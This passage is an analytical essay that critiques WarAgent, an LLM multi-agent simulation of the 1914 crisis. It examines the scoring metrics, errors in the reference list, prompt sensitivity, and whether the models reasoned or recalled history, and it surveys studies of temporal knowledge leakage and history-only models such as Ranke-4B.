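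Accepted moves go into two records. The "Board" shows which pairs of countries are at war, allied, bound by a non-intervention treaty or party to a peace agreement. The "Stick" shows whether a country has mobilised. Each country has its own copy of both, containing only what it has done, received or seen announced, so two agents can have different information about the same round. A simple program turns the records into a short paragraph for the next prompt. The agent also sees the previous round's messages and a list of its own past actions. Hua and colleagues did this to keep the prompts short, but the wording of an earlier assurance or threat is lost after one round, so a Russian agent could not go back to a reassuring message from Vienna and decide that it had been a lie.

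All eight agents move at the same time, so in the first round each reacts to the assassination without knowing how the others have reacted. In later rounds, each answers the requests it has received and starts new actions. To secure German support before acting, as Franz Joseph did, the Austro-Hungarian agent would have to request it in the first round and wait for a reply.

### The results and what the scores measure

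Hua and colleagues compared the state of each run at round 6 with a reference list based on Wikipedia. These are the averages over seven runs:

| Model | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.78 | 54.60 | 92.09 |
| Claude-2 | 60.69 | 16.76 | 97.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.28 | 7.83 | 78.06 |

The two weaker models often made choices that made no strategic sense. According to Hua and colleagues, they failed to infer that an enemy's enemy is a potential ally, so France might ally with Austria-Hungary, or Britain might declare war on France. GPT-4's choices were far more coherent. In all seven of its runs, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with Serbia. Austria-Hungary always went to war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany with Russia. France and Germany fought each other in five of the seven runs, and Britain and Germany in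 only one.

Leaving out Belgium may partly explain why Britain and Germany so rarely fought in the simulations. The British cabinet was badly split before Germany's demand to Belgium, so with no Belgium to invade, Britain staying out of a war with Germany could even be the more realistic result. Hua and colleagues did not test whether adding Belgium would change the result.

A world war broke out in every run with every model, so every run counts as an outcome match. However, WarAgent does not define "world war", and it applies the term to wars with very different sides from the real one. In one GPT-4 run, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia. In a GPT-3.5 example, Britain fought both France and Russia, and Serbia fought the United States.

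The score for declarations of war is stricter. It is the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items on the two lists together:

J = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|

Here S is the set of pairs at war in the simulation and H is the set on the reference list. The GPT-3.5 example has eight pairs at war, including two of the five on the reference list. Together the two sets contain 8 + 5 − 2 = 11 different pairs, so the run scores 2/11, or about 18 after multiplying by 100. Pairs that are in neither set do not count, so a run without any war scores 0, whereas a simple percentage of matching pairs would give it a high score.

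The same index works badly for mobilisation. In the reference list, every country except the United States mobilises. If all eight agents mobilised in every run, they would score 7/8, or 87.5. GPT-4's average is less than five points above that. Claude-2 scores best, even though Hua and colleagues call its declarations of war random.

Alliances need another measure because they form groups. Hua and colleagues assume that an ally's ally is also an ally, which turns any list of alliances into a division of the eight countries. Their reference list produces three groups. One has Britain, France, Russia and Serbia, another has Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and the United States is alone. They then calculate the *mutual information* between the simulated and historical divisions, which is how much a country's group in one division reveals about its group in the other:

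I(S, H) = Σ p(s, h) × ln [ p(s, h) / (p(s) × p(h)) ]

In this formula, p(s) is the share of the eight countries in simulated group s, p(h) is the share in historical group h, and p(s, h) is the share in both. The sum covers every pair of groups with at least one country in common. If the simulated groups are unrelated to the historical ones, p(s, h) equals p(s) × p(h) for every pair, so each logarithm is zero and the score is zero.

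The highest possible score is not 100. If the simulated groups are exactly right, the formula gives

4/8 × ln(8/4) + 3/8 × ln(8/3) + 1/8 × ln 8 = 0.974

Hua and colleagues report a score of 97.43 for a separate set of runs in which the alliances were always correct, so they seem to have multiplied the raw figure by 100 without rescaling it. They describe GPT-4's score of 77.78 as an accuracy of over 75 per cent, but the score is not a percentage.

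Worse, this version of the measure does not penalise missing alliances. If no countries ally, each of the eight forms its own group. A country's group then determines its historical bloc, so the score is again 97.43. Only alliances between countries from different historical blocs lower the score.

The formula also gives the average score for random alliances, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose three separate pairs of countries ally and the other two countries stay alone. Each pair that crosses the blocs lowers the score by 2/8 × ln 2, or about 17.3 points. Of the 28 possible pairs, 19 cross the blocs. Three random alliances would therefore score 97.4 − 3 × 17.3 × 19/28 on average, or about 62, which is slightly more than Claude-2's score. Even the run in which Britain and France joined Germany would score about 63 if the Ottoman Empire and the United States stayed unallied.

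Nguyen, Epps and Bailey (2009) had shown that chance can distort such scores, because the average score for random groupings is not constant and tends to vary more when there are few items per group. They proposed versions that correct for chance. Hua and colleagues cite a later article by the same researchers, *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (2010), for their measure, but apparently used the uncorrected version.

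GPT-4 produced the same three sensible partnerships in all seven runs. Random choices would hardly ever do that, so in this respect its alliances are still better than chance, although the score obscures it. Those partnerships give some support to the claim that its diplomatic relations came close to history, but they are also the ones that the profiles most strongly suggest.

### Errors in the reference list

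Hua and colleagues compare wars over the period from 28 June to 4 August 1914. Their reference list of wars has five pairs of countries: Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Russia and Austria-Hungary, Germany and Serbia, Russia and Germany, and France and Germany.

Two of those pairs were not yet at war on 4 August. Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia on 6 August, and Serbia declared war on Germany the same day. The list also omits Britain and Germany, which went to war on 4 August. Changing the end date would not correct the list, because any period that includes the declarations of 6 August also includes Britain's.

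The effect on the scores is large. Suppose a run exactly reproduced the declarations of war made among the eight simulated states by 4 August. Four pairs would be at war: Austria-Hungary and Serbia, Germany and Russia, Germany and France, and Germany and Britain. Three of them are among the five pairs on the reference list, so the two sets together contain 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 different pairs, and the run would score 3/6, or 50. Hua and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it means a perfect replay up to 4 August would have scored below GPT-4's average of 54.60. A perfect replay up to 6 August would have scored 5/6, or 83.

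GPT-4's score of 54.60 therefore does not mean that it got about half the wars right. Calculating the corrected average requires knowing which pairs were at war in each run, and Hua and colleagues report this in full for only one run.

The alliances on the list are also questionable. Only one of the five, the secret alliance that Germany and the Ottoman Empire signed on 2 August, was formed during the crisis. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since 1894. The British-French and Russian-Serbian pairs were not treaty alliances. In WarAgent, every country starts without allies and has to negotiate alliances after the assassination. The Austro-German alliance forms in every GPT-4 run and counts as a success, although in 1914 it already existed and was the reason Vienna turned to Berlin.

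### One run compared with July 1914

Hua and colleagues print the first five rounds of one GPT-4 run in full. It appears to be the run that they chose for discussion because it had the most declarations of war, and it is evidently the only one in which Britain fought Germany. Comparing its log with the dated record shows what the scores leave out:

| Pair of states | In the run | In 1914 | On the reference list |
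|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary and Serbia | Round 1, declared by Austria-Hungary | 28 July, by Austria-Hungary | Yes |
| Germany and Serbia | Round 2, by Germany | 6 August, by Serbia | Yes |
| Russia and Austria-Hungary | Round 2, by Russia | 6 August, by Austria-Hungary | Yes |
| Germany and Russia | Round 3, by both | 1 August, by Germany | Yes |
| France and Germany | Round 3, by France | 3 August, by Germany | Yes |
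| Britain and Germany | Round 4, by Britain | 4 August, by Britain | No |
| France and Austria-Hungary | Round 4, by Austria-Hungary | 12 August, by France | No |
| Britain and Austria-Hungary | Round 5, by both | 12 August, by Britain | No |

These are exactly the eight pairs, among the simulated states, that were at war by 12 August 1914, so on wars alone the run is a complete event match for that date. Against the published reference list, it scores only 5/8, or 62.5. It would have scored 71 if it had left out Britain's declaration of war on Germany, which is historically correct.

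The simulated sequence of events matches history poorly. Russia is at war with Austria-Hungary before it is at war with Germany, the reverse of the order in 1914. Germany declares war on Serbia, and France on Germany, whereas in 1914 Serbia declared war on Germany, and Germany on France. These differences don't affect the Jaccard index, which is calculated only from the final position and treats each pair as unordered. A researcher interested in who provoked whom would care more about these differences than about the number of pairs.

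The start of the run probably departs most from the historical record. Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia in round 1, without waiting for Germany to answer its first request for an alliance, made in the same round. Nothing in the run corresponds to Count Hoyos's mission, Tisza's opposition or the ultimatum. The action list does not include an ultimatum. An agent could write one as an ordinary message, but the program would not enforce a deadline. The Austro-Hungarian agent does demand reparations as a condition for talks, but only in round 4, after it has declared war.

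Secrecy about the alliances also leads to an unrealistic French offer in round 3. France would support Austria-Hungary against Serbia and Germany if Austria-Hungary backed the French claim to Alsace-Lorraine. Austria-Hungary had accepted an alliance with Germany in round 2, but the two published it only in round 3, so the French agent could not have known about it. No French minister would have made that offer in 1914, because the real alliance was public knowledge.

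In WarAgent, a country mobilises fully or not at all, and it cannot cancel the order. Hua and colleagues describe general mobilisation as a required step before war, yet Britain and Austria-Hungary both declare war in the printed rounds without ever mobilising. The secretary also misses other errors of the kind it is supposed to prevent, such as France accepting an alliance in round 5 that Russia had never requested.

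The pace is hard to judge because a round has no fixed length. Hua and colleagues call the rounds days when describing another run. If each round is a day, the eight declarations in the table take five days, while the real ones came between thirty and forty-five days after the assassination. Hua and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that the simulation has no communication delays, no spying and no differences in how fast armies could mobilise. They suggest replacing rounds with a clock, so that Germany and Austria-Hungary, for example, could consult each other at length before anyone declared war.

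They also list expert assessment among their methods, but under that heading they report only their own discussion of whether the agents' choices were plausible. They give no rating scale or measure of agreement between judges. The Hermanns had at least reported how often their coders agreed.

### Other starting events

To see how much the assassination mattered, Hua and colleagues replaced it with three other starting events and ran each three times with GPT-4.

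In one version, the agents learned only that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened. No war broke out in any of the three runs. France, Britain, Russia and Serbia still formed one bloc, and Germany and Austria-Hungary formed another. Austria-Hungary and Germany mobilised in the second or third round, Russia and France in the fourth, and all the other countries, including the United States, by the fifth. Hua and colleagues compare this to a cold war.

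Another version began with a naval incident that sank a British ship and killed ten people. Britain and Germany blamed each other. In one of three runs, Germany declared war on Britain. France and Austria-Hungary joined their allies, and Russia signed non-intervention treaties with both sides. In the other two runs, some countries mobilised, but the dispute ended mostly through negotiation.

The most violent event was a clash between Russia and Austria-Hungary over the Dardanelles that killed hundreds of Austro-Hungarian soldiers. It led to a general war in two of three runs. The scenario is historically strange because the strait belonged to the Ottoman Empire, which is one of the eight agents.

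Hua and colleagues conclude from these nine runs that even minor incidents can raise tensions considerably. They argue that because minor incidents are unavoidable, a major war was "bound to occur eventually".

That is far more than nine runs can support. An exact 95 per cent interval shows which underlying probabilities of war are reasonably compatible with a result. For no wars in three runs, the upper limit is the probability p at which (1 − p)³ = 0.025, or 71 per cent. For seven wars in seven runs, the lower limit is the p at which p⁷ = 0.025, or 59 per cent. The intervals are not in the paper:

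| Starting event | Runs with war | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| Anglo-German naval incident | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| Austro-Russian clash | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Assassination | 7 of 7 | 59–100% |

The three alternative events could all have the same probability of war, anywhere from 9 to 71 per cent, so the apparent rise from 0 to 1 to 2 may be due to chance. Even for the assassination, the simulated chance of peace could be as high as 41 per cent.

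There is better evidence that the assassination had a different effect from an uneventful day. Three of the ten runs stayed peaceful, and they were exactly the three with no incident. If the starting event made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. But this counts against the conclusion that war was inevitable, because it suggests that whether war comes depends on the starting event.

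A more charitable version of the argument is that war becomes likely over many incidents, even if each one is unlikely to cause it. If each incident had a one-in-three chance of causing war, ten independent incidents would lead to at least one war 98 per cent of the time. If the chance were 0.8 per cent, the bottom of the interval for the naval incident, they would do so only 8 per cent of the time. Real crises are also not independent, because governments change their alliances, armies and expectations after each one. Between 1908 and 1913 Europe went through the Bosnian annexation crisis, the Agadir crisis and two Balkan wars without a war among the great powers.

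When eight governments mobilise their armies in a run with no incident, only a sunny day, the likeliest explanation is that the instructions and profiles push them to. The real powers had not mobilised against one another in the quiet early summer of 1914. Yet such a run would score 87.5 for mobilisation, because everyone mobilised, and the two blocs that formed would earn it the maximum of 97.43 for alliances, as long as the Ottoman Empire and the United States joined neither. A high result on these two of the three scores is therefore not evidence that the agents were responding to the crisis.

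### Aggressive and cautious instructions

The instructions had a clearer effect than the starting events. In the aggressive version of the instructions, agents were told they could take aggressive actions that benefited their country and should declare war promptly where necessary. In the cautious version, they were told to be careful about decisions that would profoundly affect their country and regional stability. Hua and colleagues ran each version three times, for ten rounds per run.

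The agents declared war in the first round when they had aggressive instructions. With cautious instructions, they declared no wars in ten rounds and made only alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements. Hua and colleagues contrast the aggressive runs with the default setting, where they say the first declaration took several rounds. But in their printed example of the default setting, Austria-Hungary declares war in round 1.

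The result with cautious instructions is harder to dismiss. The cautious agents again started no wars in three runs, although they had four more rounds in which to start one than the default agents, who went to war in all seven of theirs. The countries, their grievances and the assassination were presumably all the same. If a few sentences of advice can prevent a certain or near-certain war for ten rounds, then the wars under the default setting depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Historians would recognise the question of how far the war depended on the leaders' temperament, but here the designer chooses the temperament and gives all eight governments the same one.

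The versions also differ in the questions they include, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution. The default version has three questions: whether an action can quickly achieve the country's ambition, whether it brings long-term benefits, and whether it can be reversed. The aggressive version drops the last two, while the cautious version drops the one about speed. Either change might affect the results as much as the advice itself.

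Hua and colleagues also altered the countries' profiles. They cut Germany's army and navy to about a third and tripled France's, and did the same with population and output. Neither change had a clear effect on who went to war. When they removed the history of conflict between France and Germany, the two countries no longer fought each other directly. When they gave the United States a more confident public, or a policy of seeking influence abroad, it asked Britain and France for alliances in the first round of all three runs.

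WarAgent concludes that historical grievances and national policy contribute more to war than military strength does. But the same results would appear if language models simply responded more to a stated motive than to a description of strength. A profile stating that France wants revenge on Germany is close to an instruction, whereas the agent has to work out what an army of 2.7 million implies. Describing the armies by rank as well as by number made no visible difference, so ignoring figures can't be the model's whole problem. However, there were too few runs to detect a moderate effect. The weakened Germany entered the war in rounds 2, 3 and 7 with one wording and in round 4 both times with the other. With that much variation, a delay of a round or two could easily go unnoticed.

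## Whether WarAgent's agents reasoned or remembered

GPT-4 produced the same three historical partnerships in every default run. It may have inferred them from the countries' profiles, or recalled them from the many accounts of the First World War's origins in its training data. If it recalled them, the match with 1914 would be poor evidence about how states, or models, escalate.

The model's memory of the war could affect a run in two ways. The model might repeat the history, so that each agent does what its country did in 1914. Or it might play the game as instructed while its knowledge of the war biases individual choices, for example by making Germany look like France's enemy before either has done anything. Repetition is easy to spot, since the runs would follow the historical record closely and hardly vary. Bias is much harder to detect because the runs could still contain plenty of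 unhistorical events.

Hua and colleagues anticipated the problem. They disguised the setting, and then ran two tests of whether the agents were relying on memory anyway.

### The disguise

WarAgent only thinly disguises the history. It replaces each country's name with its first letter (Austria-Hungary is Country A, Serbia is Country S), except for the United States, which keeps its name. Alsace-Lorraine becomes "two iron mines", the Dardanelles become the "Allison Strait", and the murdered archduke becomes a king.

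The published list contains no other changes, and none of those listed alters a figure, so Country B presumably still has large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined. Country F still wants revenge on Country G for the lost mines. The murder of a king could belong to many periods, but few other crises combine it with these rivalries, these army sizes and a rich, isolationist United States.

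GPT-4 could probably have named the crisis if asked. The best evidence comes from finance, where researchers also hide names to stop models from using what they remember. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o the opening statements of company earnings calls with names, numbers, places and dates masked. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93.2 per cent of the time. It also identified a 2018 call by Ethan Allen, a far less famous furniture company, from a few paragraphs about delayed shipments and a large order. WarAgent hides less than this study did, and July 1914 is at least as well documented as any of these calls.

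However, GPT-4o was directly asked to identify the company. A model choosing Country G's next move might never connect the scenario to July 1914, or the connection might not affect its choice. The Hermanns asked their players in 1961 what the scenario resembled, but Hua and colleagues do not report asking their models.

In the first round of the printed run, the German agent tells Britain that it will support its "historical ally", Austria-Hungary, although every country in the simulation starts without allies. The phrase might come from the German profile, which the paper does not print in full, or from the model's knowledge of the real alliance. Readers can't tell which from the log. It uses the real country names, so Hua and colleagues evidently changed them back, which hides whether a model ever used a real name by itself.

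### Teaching GPT-3.5 that the war never happened

For the first test, Hua and colleagues tried to change what GPT-3.5 had learned about 1914. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 108 examples describing an invented history in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the assassination and the world war never happened. One question in the set was whether Serbia had accepted the ultimatum. They went through the set three times and included some material meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

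They then did seven runs. They reasoned that at least some of these should stay peaceful if GPT-3.5 had been relying on historical facts, but none did.

| GPT-3.5 | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.38 | 7.83 | 78.06 |
| After fine-tuning | 31.02 | 15.18 | 62.12 |

(The paper's main results give the first figure as 43.28.)

Hua and colleagues conclude that the simulation may not depend on what the model learned about the war. They attribute the changes in scores to fine-tuning, which they think weakened the model's reasoning. The lower alliance score fits that explanation because it means more alliances crossed the historical blocs, and a peaceful 1914 should not make France ally with Austria-Hungary.

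But a simpler explanation for the continued wars is that the instructions describe a war game and the profiles are full of grievances, so the agents fight whatever the model has learned about the real war. GPT-3.5's agents had been starting incoherent wars all along, such as one between Serbia and the United States, and these cannot have come from memory of 1914. If this explanation is right, the test could not detect recall, because there was none to remove.

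Eight wars picked at random from the 28 pairs of countries would score about 13 on average against the reference list, and five would score about 11. GPT-3.5 scored 7.83 before fine-tuning and 15.18 afterwards, so its declarations of war were no closer to history than random ones in either case. Hua and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4, the model whose runs resembled 1914.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning replaced the real history with the false one in the model. Hua and colleagues do not report asking the fine-tuned model, outside the simulation, whether the war had happened. Even an answer that matched the false history would have been weak evidence, since training on 108 examples could change a model's answers to quiz questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge in place. In related work, Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot tell from a model's outputs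 alone whether fine-tuning it to forget something removed the information or only trained the model not to reveal it.

The disguised names complicate the test further. The training examples named Austria-Hungary and the archduke, while the runs presumably still used Country A and its king. If GPT-3.5 never connected the two, neither the false history nor the true one would have affected the runs, and Hua and colleagues would be right. But the results would look the same if GPT-3.5 did recognise the crisis and had learned the false history too shallowly for it to influence its decisions.

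Finally, the test counts only a complete absence of general war as a sign of recall. The mobilisation score fell by roughly as much as it would if one fewer country mobilised per run, assuming the United States behaved the same way in both conditions. We would expect a fall if the agents had relied on recall, but it may well be noise or damage from the training. Fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-3.5 on 108 examples on an unrelated topic would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Seven runs are also too few to rule out a moderate rise in the chance of peace.

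### Restoring the real names

In the second test, Hua and colleagues made the agents rely on memory to see how they would then behave. They restored the real country names and told the agents to replicate the historical record at the outbreak of the war. They ran each of the three models seven times.

The alliances and mobilisations now matched history almost at once. By round 2 all three models scored 97.43 for alliances, the maximum, and 100 for mobilisation. The Ottoman Empire joined the right side, the United States stayed neutral, and nobody signed a non-intervention treaty. The results hardly varied between models or between runs. Only the scores for declarations of war were low:

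| Model | Disguised names, round 6 | Real names and told to replicate history, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.60 | 14.17 |
| Claude-2 | 16.76 | 18.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.83 | 13.19 |

Hua and colleagues explain that the agents presented nearly all the wars of the whole conflict rather than only those at its outbreak. Their examples include France against Austria-Hungary and Serbia against the Ottoman Empire, which both began after 4 August.

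This cannot be the full explanation. Among the simulated countries, Britain, France, Russia and Serbia each ended up at war with Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, which makes 12 pairs. These include all five pairs on the reference list, so an agent that listed all 12 would score 5/12, or 42. Adding the American wars with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1917 would lower the score only to 5/14, or 36. No run that includes all five reference pairs can score below 18, even if every country is at war with every other.

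Scores of 13 or 14 therefore mean that many of the reference wars were missing, probably in part because the runs were scored early. If by round 2 the agents had declared one war on the reference list and two from later in 1914, the run would score 1/7, or 14. In Hua and colleagues' GPT-4 example, Austria-Hungary and Serbia are at war on the first day, but the other wars keep accumulating until the fourth day.

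Hua and colleagues treat the undisguised runs as examples of how agents behave when they remember the history. Those runs quickly reached close agreement with the historical record, and the results were much the same whichever model was used. The disguised runs were slower and more varied, and they produced relations that never existed, such as a British treaty of non-intervention with Austria-Hungary. Hua and colleagues therefore conclude that the disguise worked and that the agents were not drawing on memory.

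The argument that the agents were not reciting the First World War is convincing, because GPT-4's disguised agents rarely brought Britain to war with Germany and once even put the two on the same side.

It is a much weaker argument against a tilt, because the two sets of runs differ in three ways. The names changed, the agents were told to replicate history, and Hua and colleagues scored the runs at round 2 instead of round 6. The instruction alone could explain the close agreement and the lack of variation. Agents told to copy a well-known sequence of events should all copy the same one, while agents told to win could still act differently from one another even if they know which war they are in. An agent playing Germany that recognised 1914 might use that knowledge to avoid the historical result.

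The variation between models doesn't rule out memory either. GPT-4 came closest to history, which Hua and colleagues credit to its better reasoning. But a more capable model is probably also better at recognizing the disguised crisis, so memory would produce the same ranking.

### The missing conditions

To separate the names from the instruction, a researcher would need all four combinations, scored at the same round. WarAgent has two of them:

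| Names | Instruction | In WarAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | Play to win | Yes, scored at round 6 |
| Real | Replicate history | Yes, scored at round 2 |
| Real | Play to win | No |
| Disguised | Replicate history | No |

The most informative additional test would use real names without the instruction to replicate history. If GPT-4 scored about the same as it did with Country A and Country B, either the names do not matter or the model had recognised the crisis despite the disguise. If it scored much higher, knowledge attached to the names would be affecting its choices, and the disguise would be blocking at least some of that knowledge.

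The other missing combination also tests recognition, because an agent can follow an instruction to replicate the history of "Country G" only if it has some idea which country that is. A more direct method is to give the model the disguised text and ask which historical event, if any, it resembles. This should be done in a separate session so that the question can't influence later moves, and the question should be open-ended, unlike the Hermanns' questionnaire.

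A wrong answer would not prove that the disguise had worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because another prompt might bring out more. Even a right answer would show only that the model can recognise 1914, not that this affected its moves.

Testing whether memory affects the agents' moves requires changing the facts in their profiles. Suppose the profiles say that Country A and Country G fought a bitter war twenty years ago and that Country R has protected Country A ever since, while everything else still looks like 1914. An agent that reasons from its profile should look to Country R for help, while one that remembers the real war would lean toward Country G. The change has to reverse a relationship that is central to the historical account, so that reasoning and memory would lead to different alliances.

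Some of WarAgent's own experiments come close to this. France and Germany no longer fought each other when Hua and colleagues removed their history of conflict from the profiles. This is decent evidence that the agents used the profiles, since France and Germany are at war in any account of 1914. Hua and colleagues do not give the number of runs. If they did three, as in several of their other experiments, and France and Germany were as likely to fight as in the default runs, chance alone would produce this result about 2 per cent of the time.

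Changing military strength, however, had no clear effect, which suggests that the agents were following a remembered story, since a government reasoning about its prospects should care how strong its army is. But the agents may have paid little attention to numbers, so the evidence for memory is weak. Still, GPT-4 may have done some of each, using the profiles where they state a motive and falling back on a familiar pattern elsewhere.

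### Whether models can ignore what they know

A designer could drop the disguise and tell each agent that it is July 1914 and that it knows nothing of later events. Several recent studies have tested such instructions, mostly on modern events. The instructions work for some questions, but they are least reliable for the questions where a replay of 1914 would most need them.

*Ex-ante inference* means reasoning from an earlier date without using later knowledge. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on it with four kinds of task. For one, they collected about 300 major, unpredictable events from 2007 to 2022, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. They first checked that a model could give the date of an event, because it could not leak a date it had never learned. They then told the model to assume an earlier date, asked when the event happened, and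 counted an exactly correct answer as a leak.

These are the percentages of leaks when the prompt also told the model not to use later information:

| Model | 1 week before the event | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The models date from 2024. At one week, GPT-4o's rate was 67.3 per cent without the explicit warning and much lower with it, but the warning did not help Gemini. Asking a model to check its answer for later knowledge and redo it if necessary usually worked best, and lowered Gemini's rate to 20.0 per cent.

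All three models leaked more when the pretended date was close to the event. This matters for 1914, where the agents act days or weeks before the declarations of war. But part of the difference may be luck, because the question reveals that the event happens, and a model that guesses a day in the coming week will be right about one time in seven.

Asking for a date also makes the forbidden knowledge obvious. In a replay of July 1914, the German agent instead has to decide whether to support Austria-Hungary, and knowledge of the war could affect that decision without appearing in it.

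Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether models could answer as if it were an earlier date. When a question asked directly about something that changed after that date, models gave the earlier answer about 82.5 per cent of the time. When the later event was only a cause of the answer, they did so about 19.2 per cent of the time. For instance, a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled. If it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic, although the question never mentioned it.

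Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70 to 72 per cent of the time, against 13 to 15 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way. However, telling an ordinary model to think step by step can lower its success rate. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that GPT-4o's rate fell from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent on a more strictly scored selection of the same indirect questions. They suspect that the extra steps bring up the facts the model is supposed to leave out. WarAgent's prompts also take the model through several steps.

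Asai and colleagues got better results by having the model first state its cutoff date, and then a relevant fact from before that date, with the year. This raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66.4 per cent.

They also built a test from 900 historical events, many of them wars and battles, from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first. For each event, the model is told to pretend that the date is zero to nine years earlier and is asked whether the event has ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered no 72.0 per cent of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5 per cent with the two preliminaries. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the right answer is always no. A model that denied every event, including those before the pretended date, would score 100 per cent.

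Forecasting gives a better measure of knowledge that affects a model's answers without appearing in them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only information from before 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

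Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, which would be a problem for simulations of a crisis as widely written about as July 1914.

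Two checks suggest that the later questions were not harder. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

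Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8 per cent of the written explanations referred to nothing after the cutoff, so they gave almost no sign of the problem. Yet these models had a larger gap than the others, 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly. This is compatible with DeepSeek-R1's good results on the indirect questions, because the two studies measure different things. A model may be good at working out which answer it ought to give when one later event separates the alternatives, and still forecast better because the results were in its training data.

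Sensible justifications are weak evidence that WarAgent's agents reasoned. Hua and colleagues judged the agents partly by whether their choices fitted their countries' interests, and the researchers explain Britain's moves by its wish to avoid Germany or support France. A model that had memorized which side Britain took could produce the same explanation.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the most sweeping objection. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of the time for later ones. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40 per cent of the time.

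They argue that a lower score after 2010 would not have helped. A researcher wants the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at the earlier date. A correct forecast from the full model could come from skill or memory, while a wrong one could come from real ignorance or from the model playing someone who does not know. In a 1914 simulation, therefore, Britain fighting Germany does not show foresight, and Britain staying out does not show that the model answered without using its knowledge of the war.

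Strictly, this proves only that outputs cannot show whether the agents reasoned or remembered unless we make further assumptions. An experiment with reversed alliances could still make one explanation much more likely than the other. But the doubt would remain for any model trained on text about the war, so some researchers now use models whose training text ends before the events they are asked about.

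## Models and crises for which the outcome is unknown

A model cannot have learned how a crisis ended if its training text stops before the crisis began. Researchers can either train a new model only on old text, which for July 1914 means text from 1913 or earlier, or use a modern model and pick a crisis that broke out after its training ended. Models trained on old text can be tested on the July 1914 crisis, but they reason poorly. Modern models reason far better, but the crises that began after their training are so recent that governments have not opened their files.

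### Ranke-4B

Ranke-4B is a family of language models from the Universities of Zurich and Cologne. Each has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), both small figures by current standards. The five versions were trained on text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev's summary of the project page.

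In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the world war that followed. They think no prompt can fully remove that hindsight, so they train each of their models from scratch on text from before its cutoff date.

Whether this works depends largely on the dates in library catalogues. Daniel Göttlich described the team's rules in a Hacker News discussion, iamwil's *History LLMs* (2025). The team drops a document if its source marks the date as uncertain. If a document has several possible dates, they use the latest, so a pamphlet dated "1912 or 1915" would stay out of the 1913 version. During training, they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. These rules are sensible, but they don't catch a wrong date that the catalogue lists as certain.

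According to project material quoted elsewhere in the *History LLMs* discussion, users who ask the 1913 version about "the gravest dangers to peace" get answers that mention Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions. This need not be a leak of later knowledge, since newspapers in 1912 and 1913 covered the Balkan wars heavily. But "Austro-German ambitions" reflects the view from London, Paris or St Petersburg, and a minister in Vienna would more likely have named Serbia or Russia.

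The exact cutoff of the training text also matters, because Serbia fought the Second Balkan War in the summer of 1913. The discussion's title describes the texts as "pre-1913", while the project gives 1913 as the cutoff. A designer would have to find out whether the training text covers the war and, if it doesn't, describe the war in the prompt. A participant in the discussion also asked how a model trained on everything up to 1913 could represent that year in particular. Another replied that the team apparently trained it first on text up to 1900 and then on text from 1900 to 1913. If so, the model's answers should lean towards the last years before the First World War.

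### Adapting a modern model instead

Training a model from scratch is expensive. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model with the right examples could be used instead, using passages from books published between 1905 and 1914.

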